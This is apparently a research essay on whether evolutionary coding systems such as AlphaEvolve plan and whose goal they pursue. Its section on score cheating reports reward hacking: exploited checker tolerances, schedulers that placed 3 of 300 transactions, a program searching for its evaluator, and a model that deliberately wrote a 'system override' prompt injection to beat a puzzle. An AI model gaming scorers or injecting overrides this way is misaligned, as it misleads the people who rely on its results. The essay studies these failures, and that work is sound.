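Some descriptions are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues show this with an actor-critic system, like the one that chose between two levers. We can accurately describe it as two agents or, in less detail, as one. A third description, in which only the critic is an agent, looks plausible but wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, so a safety analysis based on it would miss what the system is doing.

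This reply also helps with specifying goals precisely. When two descriptions predict the same behaviour, we can look for a situation where their predictions differ. Arghal and colleagues did this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid towards a target. When the model needed a key to open a door in its way, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The description "it wants to reach the target" had seemed complete until they changed the grid. Reversing AlphaEvolve's scorer would test that system in the same way.

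Rajcic and Søgaard accept part of this reply, since they don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the tools only where those assumptions fit. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a measurement made under these conditions can be called objective. This matters little for AlphaEvolve, because someone who wants to predict the effect of changing the scorer can draw the boundary around everything except the scorer.

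The reply is weaker when we need predictions about situations unlike any we have observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that past behaviour only partly determines what an agent will do in a new environment, even if we assume that it acts on an internal model of the world. The reversed scorer is an example. In ordinary runs the statement and the scores agree, so wherever we draw the boundary, we can't learn from those runs which one the model would follow if they conflicted.

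## Whether these systems plan

Planning, unlike selection, requires predicting where a step leads before taking it. In AlphaEvolve, planning could happen in the outer loop when it chooses which programs to build on, in the proposing model as it writes a candidate, or in the evolved program as it runs. Planning in one doesn't imply planning in the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Selection and control

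In his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it, and try again. Earlier attempts don't make later options better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one path through the world. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, so every turn it makes affects the result.

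Neither selection nor control has to involve planning. A thermostat is a controller that follows a fixed rule. A chess program is also a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by trying out many on an internal board. Demski describes this combination, a controller with selection inside it, as the best known way to build a powerful controller.

AlphaEvolve's outer loop closely fits the description of selection. It can run any program it receives, a failed packing leaves the problem unchanged, and the mathematicians mostly care about the best program at the end.

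However, Demski points out that a good search also involves some control. Each test uses computing time that the search can't get back, so it matters which option the search tests next. A search can try everything if tests take almost no computing time, but it has to get the answer right almost immediately if they take an extremely large amount. AlphaEvolve's tests are quick to run for some problems and very slow for others, so how much a good guess helps varies enormously. Some search algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and use it to plan their next test. AlphaEvolve's loop picks parents by a rule that favours high scores and leaves the guessing to the language model.

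### Trying things out before committing

The argument that the loop doesn't plan is that it scores finished programs, so it doesn't need to predict anything. In the circle-packing example, the loop detected that a central circle of radius 0.12 was too big only by running the program that drew it.

But some planners also work by trying things out. The chess program does this on its internal board. *Control vs Selection*, an essay responding to Demski, gives the example of someone who considers a few blueprints for a house and builds only one. AlphaEvolve similarly tries thousands of programs in a sandbox, where failures do no harm, and commits only to the one it returns.

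The comparison with blueprints is weak for most mathematical problems. A blueprint represents a house that doesn't exist yet, and it can be wrong. A packing in the sandbox is already the packing the mathematicians want, so its score doesn't predict anything. The comparison works better when the score stands for something the loop can't test. In generalizer mode, for example, scores for a few sizes stand for all the others. These scores are then a kind of prediction, but people designed the scorer, and the loop never checks whether the prediction is right.

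The loop also doesn't look more than one step ahead. A chess program may sacrifice a piece because its search found a gain three moves later. An outer loop with similar foresight would sometimes build on a weak program because it predicted a strong one two edits later. AlphaEvolve's database does keep some weak programs, but it keeps them for variety, without estimating where each will lead. At most, then, the loop plans which program to return at the end.

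### What 121 searches looked like

A search guided by foresight should leave different records from one that relies on trial and error. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collects the records of 121 runs on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and five language models, and produced 10,672 different programs. None of the runs used AlphaEvolve, and each had only 100 rounds, far fewer than a full AlphaEvolve run.

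The typical winning program was only six edits away from the initial program in mathematics, and four in the contests. Since a typical run produced about 100 programs, most of the work went into branches that didn't lead to the winner. This alone is weak evidence against planning, because a chess program also discards most of the moves it considers. But a planner can reject a bad idea before building it, whereas these systems wrote and tested every one. The discarded programs may also have contributed to the winner, since prompts can include programs outside its direct line of descent.

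#### Bringing back deleted code

The return of deleted code is stronger evidence against foresight. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had already appeared in the same line of descent and been removed. The main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing.

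In one run on the Heilbronn problem, an edit changed a setting called the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Four rounds later, another edit restored the old line. The search then deleted it again and brought it back a second time. Across the runs, a deleted line typically returned after five rounds, and the share of returning lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

Some of this repetition may be useful, since restoring a line can make sense if the rest of the program has changed. But a planner that remembered its earlier attempts would repeat them less as it learned more, and these searches repeated more as they went on. One likely reason is that the model receives only what the scaffold puts in each prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest including the history of deletions.

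The format of the model's output also makes a large difference. On one contest problem, when a DeepSeek reasoning model produced edits to the program, 20% of the lines it changed were old lines brought back with different numbers. When the same model rewrote the whole program each time, this fell to 2%. Some of the model's apparent lack of foresight may therefore come from the output format the scaffold requires.

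#### Common edits and useful edits

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine overlapping types. The most common type was tuning, which changes numerical settings and leaves the method alone. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer:

- Adding or removing an outside software library multiplied the odds of an improvement by 3.58.
- Making the same calculation run faster multiplied them by 1.61.
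- Replacing a core part of the algorithm multiplied them by 1.55.

Models that could predict well which edits would help might make more of them, but only up to a point, because a program that has just gained a good optimization library can't gain it again, while its settings can always change. Tuning was also more common among the edits that set a new best score than among edits in general, so it wasn't wasted. The largest figure is the least certain, because edits involving outside libraries were the only type whose classification failed a check against a human's labels. Agreement was good for the other types.

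#### Repeating a breakthrough

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether breakthroughs were lucky by taking 36 edits that had set a new best score and, for each, giving a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original program's score. They conclude that a breakthrough's gain is broadly reproducible even though the exact program isn't.

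This conclusion is too strong, because the 76% refers to the whole score, not the improvement. In the circle-packing example, the breakthrough raised the score from 1.0 to 1.1036. A replay that left the parent program unchanged would reach 91% of the new score without reproducing any of the gain. The experiment shows that the prompt reliably leads to working programs, and in one circle-packing case the replays matched the original score almost exactly. But it provides little evidence that the model foresaw the typical breakthrough.

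#### Replacing the search with a tuner

In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and replaced the rest of the search with Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for tuning settings. The method fits a model to the scores so far, uses it to predict which settings are worth trying, and updates the model after each test. A language model chose which numbers to tune in each program, typically six. The optimizer then ran 24 tests per program, the first eight with randomly chosen values.

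Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned program with the final result of its run in 15 cases, and it did at least as well in 13. The most extreme case was a Heilbronn problem, where the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886.

Much of the late progress in these mathematical searches therefore required no insight into the problem. The tuner is also closer to a planner than the loop it replaced, because it predicts a test's result before choosing to run that test. Demski describes this kind of planned testing, and a few lines of ordinary statistics were enough to provide it. The experiment is less informative about the early part of a run, when the search settles on the method that the tuner later adjusts.

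#### Public and private scores

On the contest problems, the search used a public score as a proxy for the private tests that determined the contest's real ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of a framework and a problem on the private tests. The private score improved along with the public one in nine combinations, got worse in another nine, and didn't change in the other 12.

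The paper says that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they gained on the public tests and lost on the private ones. But its counts show that three did: EvoX on three of eight problems, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. The results also varied a lot between frameworks. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result rose by 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

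A planner aiming for a good private result would treat the public score as evidence and consider how it might be misleading. The loop favors higher public scores, so any caution must come from the model or the people who design the tests. These figures come only from programming contests, and many mathematical problems have no hidden test because the scorer can fully check the construction.

### Planning inside the model

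The proposing model is more likely to plan than the loop is. It can plan in writing, as it did on the block-stacking problem, where it derived a recurrence before writing any code. It might also plan without writing anything down, and researchers have looked for this by examining the activity inside language models.

In the best-known example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Before the experiment, Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

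Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. They counted activity as planning only if it represented a later word and if suppressing it changed both that word and the words leading up to it. By this standard, Gemma improvised its rhyme for the same couplet. On short programming tasks, it planned in some places and improvised in others, even within one program.

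One of those tasks is close to what AlphaEvolve's model does. Gemma had to write code for the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. It correctly used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. As it wrote the opening bracket, its internal activity already represented the 2 that would come about a dozen characters later. When the researchers suppressed this activity, Gemma instead wrote a simpler rule that gave wrong answers. So the model had committed to at least part of the formula before writing it. But this is a standard formula, and remembering how it ends is much easier than predicting whether a new construction will work.

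#### How far ahead models look

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a similar standard. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and must also shape the text leading up to it. The paper tests five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening that representation in models that had failed often corrected them.

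Rhyming couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models rhyme with a different sound about 40% of the time by altering the internal representation of the rhyme. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models had a target sound but did not prepare for it. Even the largest models rarely planned several words ahead.

Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead internally when they reason in writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity at each point in its reasoning. They used 12 sets of tasks, three of them in mathematics. When the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the probes did no better than chance until it had almost finished counting.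 On easier questions, they could detect a rough guess early on, but on almost all the tasks this guess was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to reply without reasoning.

How far ahead a model's internal activity carries information about its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained for particular problems. On one path-finding problem, their activity contained information about steps far ahead, while on text generated from a formal grammar, this information steadily decreased with distance.

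These results suggest that if AlphaEvolve's model makes a long plan, much of it is probably in the model's written reasoning. But the models in these studies are much weaker than the best current ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that hidden planning increased with model size. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage hidden planning, because a model that trains on its own output has to deal with the results of its bad choices.

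#### A model with a map

Arghal and colleagues studied planning in a task with an explicit goal. In the same grid experiments that tested whether a model would pick up a useless key, they compared the model's moves with the shortest routes and used probes to look for a map and a plan. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving right.

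The probes could identify about 70% of the squares from the model's activity before it began reasoning. The decoded map was blurry but usually placed the target within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. A model can therefore plan sensibly and still make a bad move because its picture of the grid is wrong.

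Arghal and colleagues then tried to decode the next ten moves at once. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. But the probe was better before reasoning at predicting the first five moves together, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. Still, the pattern suggests that the model first represents a rough version of the route and that reasoning narrows this to the next move.

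It isn't clear that the model uses the plan the probes found. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about later output that researchers can read from a model and information that drives that output. Arghal and colleagues have good evidence only for the first kind. The model's choice of moves changed only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

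#### From rhymes to mathematics

To propose a good edit, a model has to choose a target because it predicts a better score, then write towards that target. The rhyme and grid experiments don't test the first step, since the first line sets the rhyme and the prompt gives the target square.

Fixing a target too early can be a fault in mathematics. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, noted that when Claude faked its reasoning on a calculation, it seemed to choose the answer first and then find steps that led to it. Most definitions would count this as planning, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

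Researchers can also train a model to plan in writing. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover that writes a general idea and a detailed plan before the steps of a formal proof. To create training examples, a teacher model reads a finished proof and writes a plan that could have led to it, without using anything revealed only later in the proof. Such a model writes plans because it is trained to, but a written plan is useful evidence of foresight only if the proof depends on it.

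A more direct test for AlphaEvolve would be to have the proposing model forecast each edit's score before the scorer runs it. Accurate forecasts on unfamiliar problems would show that the model can predict the effects of its edits. If the edits also got worse when the model could not make these forecasts, that would be good evidence that it uses them to plan. Until someone runs this test, the derivations the model writes before its code are the best evidence that it sometimes plans, but they provide little evidence about the thousands of small edits in a long run.

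### Programs that search

A program evolved in search mode is itself a search. Like the outer loop, it works by selection, but on a smaller scale. It tests each change by making it and doesn't need to predict what the change will do. Other evolved programs could plan in a stronger sense, for example by working out the consequences of several moves before choosing one, as a chess program does.

An evolved program can plan even if the process that produced it doesn't. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour based on predictions about how to reach an outcome from behaviour that exists because a process selected it for reaching that outcome. Natural selection produced people, who plan constantly, without planning itself. Similarly, an outer loop could produce a program that plans just by keeping whichever programs scored best.

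The language model might not need much foresight to write such a program either. Simulated annealing, a search that accepts some bad changes early on and fewer later, is a standard method found in many textbooks and programs. A model can reproduce it with rough settings, and the scorer then picks out the versions that work. One Heilbronn run improved when an edit deleted the program's final phase of random shaking and changed several settings. If the model had foreseen that this phase wouldn't help, it would have had no reason to add it.

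A reader commenting on *Optimisation* points out that someone who plans may deliberately set up a process that doesn't, as a programmer does when using a genetic algorithm. A model that knew it couldn't calculate the best packing might sensibly decide to write a random search. The code would look the same as if the model had written it from habit.

A program that searches less is sometimes better evidence that the model that wrote it was planning. In one contest run that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the parent program tried many graph sizes and estimated a score for each. The model replaced this search with a rule that gave the size directly, and the score rose. The new program had less to work out while it ran because the model had supplied the rule in advance, either by deriving it or by remembering something similar.

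## What cheating on the score shows about whose goal is pursued

When the scorer is flawed, the score conflicts with what the mathematicians wanted, so the search has to favour one or the other. Ordinary AlphaEvolve runs can't show which it favours, because the problem statement and the scorer agree.

A small change to the five-circle problem creates such a conflict. Computers round numbers, so two circles that exactly touch may seem to overlap slightly, and a checker needs some tolerance. Suppose someone sets the tolerance too high, at 0.01, both for overlaps between circles and for circles that stick out of the square. Every radius in the best packing can then grow by 0.005. This raises the score by 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, from 1.1036 to 1.1286, but the result is no longer a packing. With 26 circles, even a tolerance of 0.0002 would add 0.0026, more than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier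 record.

The statement still requires that the circles don't overlap, so a system that followed it would stop at 1.1036. The outer loop would favour anything higher because "nothing in the loop depends on geometry", as *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) notes with a similar circle example.

### Flawed scorers in mathematics

In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. Some flaws arose because the scorer checked only separate points for conditions that should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. Others came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

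The first problem tried with AlphaEvolve was about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that made the estimates inaccurate and got "impossibly high scores".

In another case, AlphaEvolve was searching for the smallest possible number of triangles in a network with a given density of connections. It produced 100 lists of numbers, each describing a network. The scorer plotted each network as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area underneath. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a better score than the correct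 answer would have. When the mathematicians replaced the straight lines with a curve that could never dip below the true one, the search converged on the correct solution.

In this experiment, the mathematicians did not tell AlphaEvolve what problem it was solving, because they expected the problem to be too easy if they did. The model could not have knowingly betrayed their intention, since it had only a request for lists of numbers and the scores those lists received.

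A scorer can also leave out part of the goal. In a problem adapted from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task was to place rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and column had exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The prompt called for a method that worked for every *n*, but the scorer tested only values of *n* that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all of those, such as 45 tiles on a 36 × 36 grid, where an easy construction uses 70. One program that did this gave inconsistent results for other sizes. Nothing here suggests that the model was cheating. A program that also worked at the other sizes would have scored no higher, so the search did not select for one.

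Other mathematicians have had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that falls as a step-by-step procedure repairs the irregular points of a geometric shape. In early runs, the evolved functions used signs of how long the procedure had been running, such as the number of objects it had created. A function can fall steadily by tracking time without measuring geometric progress. Revising the setup until it matched the intended mathematics took longer than any other part of the project.

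### Three transactions out of 300

Oved and colleagues, who compared evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of tokens, also re-ran winning programs to check whether the programs had done the task. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The top-scoring program scheduled only three of them, but it scored about five times the baseline from independent sampling. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

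| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs in which the best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between data centres | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between data centres | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
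| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their scorers fully check the output. So this kind of search doesn't always lead to cheating, even over thousands of candidates.

Most of the exploits were rare, but people usually run a search several times and report the best result. If each run has a 3 in 120 chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of 40 runs does so is 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64%. Removing the exploits from the scheduling task cut evolution's largest advantage over sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

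### Accident or intent

An exploit can win because the model makes an accidental mistake that selection amplifies, or because the model looks for a flaw in how its work will be scored. In the first case, only the search loop is following the flawed score. In the second, the model is pursuing the score too, rather than what the mathematicians meant.

Either could happen in the five-circle problem. Suppose the model calculates 0.1036 for the central radius and rounds it up to 0.11. The central circle now overlaps each corner circle by 0.0064, which the faulty checker accepts, and the score of 1.11 beats every genuine packing. The loop makes this program a parent, and further selection can push the score towards 1.1286. Or the model could work out that the checker has a tolerance and deliberately add 0.005 to every radius. In search mode, even a simple hill-climbing program with the same overlap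 rule would inflate the circles by itself. The final arrangement would be the same in all three cases.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes what looks like accidental cheating. The evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep, up to a fixed limit. In two of four early runs, the winning program lacked the step that cut its selection down to the limit. The scorer didn't check the selection's length, so the program scored exactly as well as a model with no limit. In a later run, a program gained from a change to code that was supposed to stay unchanged, but the default prompt hadn't mentioned that restriction.

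*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports an exploit that is much harder to explain as a slip. On the same data-broadcasting task that Oved and colleagues used, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that looked for the evaluator and tried to use it to compare its own options. A model can leave out a line by accident, but it is unlikely to write code that looks for an evaluator unless it expects one to exist.

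Selection can spread both kinds of exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if one exploit dominates the choice of parents, its descendants can take over the population and make the rest of the search meaningless. In the system it presents, a separate agent inspects each candidate and excludes suspected exploits from becoming parents. This addresses the spread of exploits without having to establish why the model wrote them.

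#### Exploits in independent samples

Sampling programs independently, without showing the model any scores or earlier programs, could help show whether exploits are accidental or whether the model uses scores to find weaknesses in the checker. Accidental exploits should appear about as often in independent samples as new ones do in a search loop, but they would not spread to later programs. If the model is using scores to find weaknesses, new exploits should be more common in the loop.

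Oved and colleagues don't give an exploit rate for their 8,000 independent samples, but probably none found the scheduling exploit, because evolution could hardly have led by a factor of five if any had. The numbers are too small for that absence to be much evidence of deliberate exploitation. The evolutionary systems produced about 24,000 candidates on this task, and exploits won three runs, which is roughly one discovery per 8,000 candidates. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain no exploits about 37% of the time.

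The choice of model may matter more. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs they checked was an exploit. At the original rate of exploits, that would happen only about 5% of the time. The first model may have been more inclined to cheat, or it may just have made this particular mistake more often.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it made small edits. In one case, a program meant to balance work among a large model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, gave zero weight to 97% of the experts. Rewriting a whole file gives a model more opportunities both to make mistakes and to cheat, so this result fits either explanation.

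#### What the model writes

The clearest evidence of intent in AlphaEvolve comes from a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented. Three guards stand in front of three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind one particular door. The player may ask two yes/no questions. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the questions and chose a door, while cheap language models played the guards. The score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

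Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time. It earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models couldn't reliably follow questions of the form "if I asked you whether..., would you say yes?". AlphaEvolve first tried to make its questions clearer, which raised the average to $94. In its written reasoning, AlphaEvolve's model then proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to make a language model abandon its instructions. It described this as a way to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. After several attempts, AlphaEvolve won the full $110 with a message telling the guard that a system override required it to be truthful.

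The model did this deliberately, since it identified the rules and chose to go around them. A system whose only goal was to solve the puzzle could have stopped at the perfect strategy. But the loop continued after the puzzle was solved, showing the model a score below the maximum and prompting it for something better. This gave the model a reason to keep trying, though the model itself chose the attack.

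A written plan to exploit the score is good evidence that a model intended to do so. When the written reasoning contains nothing suspicious, intent is harder to judge, because the model may have made a mistake or left its reasons out. In a related game, AlphaEvolve had to identify hidden functions by questioning a cheap model that knew them and had been told not to reveal them. The best programs became quick at tricking the model into revealing the function. Georgiev and colleagues quote no reasoning for this case, so the tricks could have come from selection among many phrasings, without a plan.

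Staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research jointly investigated agents in an OpenAI evaluation and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how they were scored, rather than to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

#### Hiding the scorer

Researchers can also hide the scorer and see whether the cheating stops. If exploits are accidents, hiding the scorer's code should barely change how often the model writes them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports a version of this experiment with coding agents. Its tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' performance on the original tasks, which could be passed without cheating. That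 performance recovered when agents could read the tests but not edit them, though they could still cheat by writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

This is good evidence that the agents' exploits depended on information about the tests rather than being random slips. It doesn't show that passing was no longer their goal, because without the tests they had no practical way to cheat. The agents could also inspect files and revise their work over many steps, unlike AlphaEvolve's model, which returns one edit per call.

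In the triangle problem, AlphaEvolve found the exploit without being told what the problem was, because it still received scores, so hiding other information may not help. A more complete test for AlphaEvolve would repeat a search with a known flaw in the scorer under three conditions: the model is given the scorer's code and the scores, only the scores, or neither. The loop would still select by score in all three. If exploits were equally likely to first appear in each condition, they would probably be accidents. A large drop when the model was given less information would suggest that it had been using that information to find them.

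### The score during a run, the intention between runs

When an exploit won, the outer loop followed the score, which supports the scaffold view's claim that the scorer sets the direction of a run. But these reports overrepresent successful exploits, because a search that never finds a flaw leaves nothing to report. A perfect maximizer of the score would have found an exploit in all 120 scheduling runs, since the same flawed scorer would have given one a high score, but in 117 of them the winning program was not an exploit.

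The scorer didn't require a complete schedule, so the model must have been much of the reason those runs didn't exploit that flaw. It mostly wrote programs meant to do the task as described, and the loop could select only from what the model wrote. So the goal in the problem statement still influences the result when the scorer is wrong, because it makes exploits less likely to appear. Once an exploit does appear, the loop has no way to favor programs that do the task as described.

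When the mathematicians notice an exploit, they fix the scorer between runs to match what they intended. This partly answers whether the goal belongs to the scorer or to the people behind it, since the scorer determines what the system searches for during a run, but people can change the scorer before the next one. They can only correct an exploit if they notice it. Georgiev and colleagues caught the triangle exploit because they knew the best possible score and AlphaEvolve had beaten it. On an open problem, where the best possible score is unknown, a slightly inflated score can look just like a new record.

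## What changes when the agents run the search themselves

AlphaEvolve can't fix a bad scorer, restart a failed run or notice that another problem looks more promising. Mathematicians do that work, which is one reason to call the system an optimizer rather than an agent. Several newer systems give parts of this work to language models, along with decisions that AlphaEvolve's outer loop makes by a fixed rule. As people hand more of the search to the models, the scaffold shrinks and the goal becomes harder to attribute to it.

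### Rewriting the search rule

In AlphaEvolve, the rule for choosing parent programs stays the same throughout a run. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that can replace its own rule. One loop evolves candidate programs. When progress stalls, a second loop gives the language model the current programs, the earlier search rules and how well each rule worked, and the model writes a new rule. For example, a circle-packing search that got stuck by always editing its best program might switch to a rule that favours unusual arrangements.

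EvoX starts by choosing parents at random. It did better than three other evolutionary systems on most of the tasks its developers tried, including 96% of those in mathematics and systems engineering. But EvoX still uses the score to evaluate its search rules, so it cannot detect when the score measures the wrong thing. This may be part of why it overfitted on three of eight contest problems when Pelleriti and colleagues tested it.

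*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) gives the model more freedom. A "meta-agent" reads the record of candidates, failures and costs, then edits either the search procedure or the working conditions of the agents doing the search. It can't edit the scorer or the record of candidates, because separate code protects both. If it could, it might raise the score without improving any program.

### Mathematicians as the outer loop

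For the finite field Kakeya problem, people connected three AI systems by hand. Whenever AlphaEvolve found a good construction, Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think for an exact formula for the size of the set, with a proof, and then compared the formula with the sizes AlphaEvolve had recorded. In three dimensions, the formula *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 gives 53 points out of 125 when *p* = 5, and a computer can confirm this by listing the set.

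In one case, they also had AlphaProof translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and used only material already in Lean's mathematical library.

The chain couldn't be completed in four dimensions because Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof themselves. They did the same in five dimensions. In a related search for Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve built such complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The mathematicians switched to simpler surfaces, brought in ideas from probability and found a better construction than AlphaEvolve's.

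Only the mathematicians had the goal of proving a theorem about small Kakeya sets, and they decided what to do when a tool failed. AlphaEvolve minimized an average size, Deep Think analysed the construction it received, and AlphaProof formalized the proof it received. This case favours the broad form of the scaffold view, in which the goal belongs to the people who set up the scorer.

### A coding agent in place of the loop

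The clearest description of what AlphaEvolve's model doesn't control comes from Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*. Let *P* be the set of programs so far, with their scores. In AlphaEvolve,

new program = Generate(Sample(*P*)),

where Sample picks the parents and Generate writes the edit. The language model does only the generating. Chen and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, replace both operations with a coding agent:

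new program = Agent(*P*, *K*, *f*),

where *K* is a collection of reference documents and *f* is the scorer. The agent decides which old programs to study, what to read, when to run the scorer and how to respond to a failed test. It may edit and test many times before it submits a program, and its conversation history gives it a lasting memory of what it has tried.

Chen and colleagues tested this on software rather than mathematics. They had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on NVIDIA's chips. The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Its code ran up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source alternative.

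In a separate comparison, the agent did about 31% better than the best of three evolutionary systems that ran for the same length of time. The agent may have read and written more tokens in that time, which could explain some of its advantage.

A little of the outer loop remains. Fixed code saves a new version only if it gives correct results and is at least as fast as the best one so far. Another mechanism suggests new directions when the agent stalls or repeats itself.

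Other systems divide control differently. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) mentions CORAL, in which agents can inspect every earlier attempt and choose which ones to build on but can't see the grader, and ReASearch, in which a single agent decides what to evaluate. AgenticEvolve itself is an exception to the trend toward agent-run search, since it puts long-running agents back inside an evolutionary search with separate populations.

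These agents weaken the scaffold view's strongest point, that only ordinary code kept AlphaEvolve working towards one aim for days, because an agent with a memory can now do the same. The agent could also notice if low-scoring programs began to produce better descendants and start building on those programs, whereas AlphaEvolve's loop would keep favouring high scores. The agent still can't change the scorer. So the goal remains in the scaffold if it lies in whatever defines success, but much of it has moved to the agent if it lies in whatever keeps working towards success.

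### Training the model on the score

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) instead keeps the loop fixed and changes the model. Its method, TTT-Discover, applies reinforcement learning to the one problem it is trying to solve. The model writes candidates, the scorer grades them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring candidates more likely. As Chen and colleagues point out, a fixed rule still chooses which earlier candidates to build on.

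Training a model on the scores moves some of the criterion for success from the scaffold into the model. In the five-circle problem, AlphaEvolve's model would be as likely to suggest a central radius of 0.12 at the end of a run as at the start, given the same prompt. A model trained on the scores should suggest 0.1036 more often than it did before training. If someone then reversed the scorer, the trained model would keep suggesting large packings until further training changed its parameters again.

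This could make the effects of a faulty scorer harder to undo. Suppose the overlap check is too tolerant and the model learns to let circles overlap slightly. Fixing the check wouldn't change what the model had learned, so the mathematicians would have to retrain the model or go back to the original one.

Even then, the model may have learned only to write the kind of program that scores well on this problem, not to pursue the score itself. One test would be to change the problem so that the trained model's usual kind of program scores badly, and see whether the model adapts.

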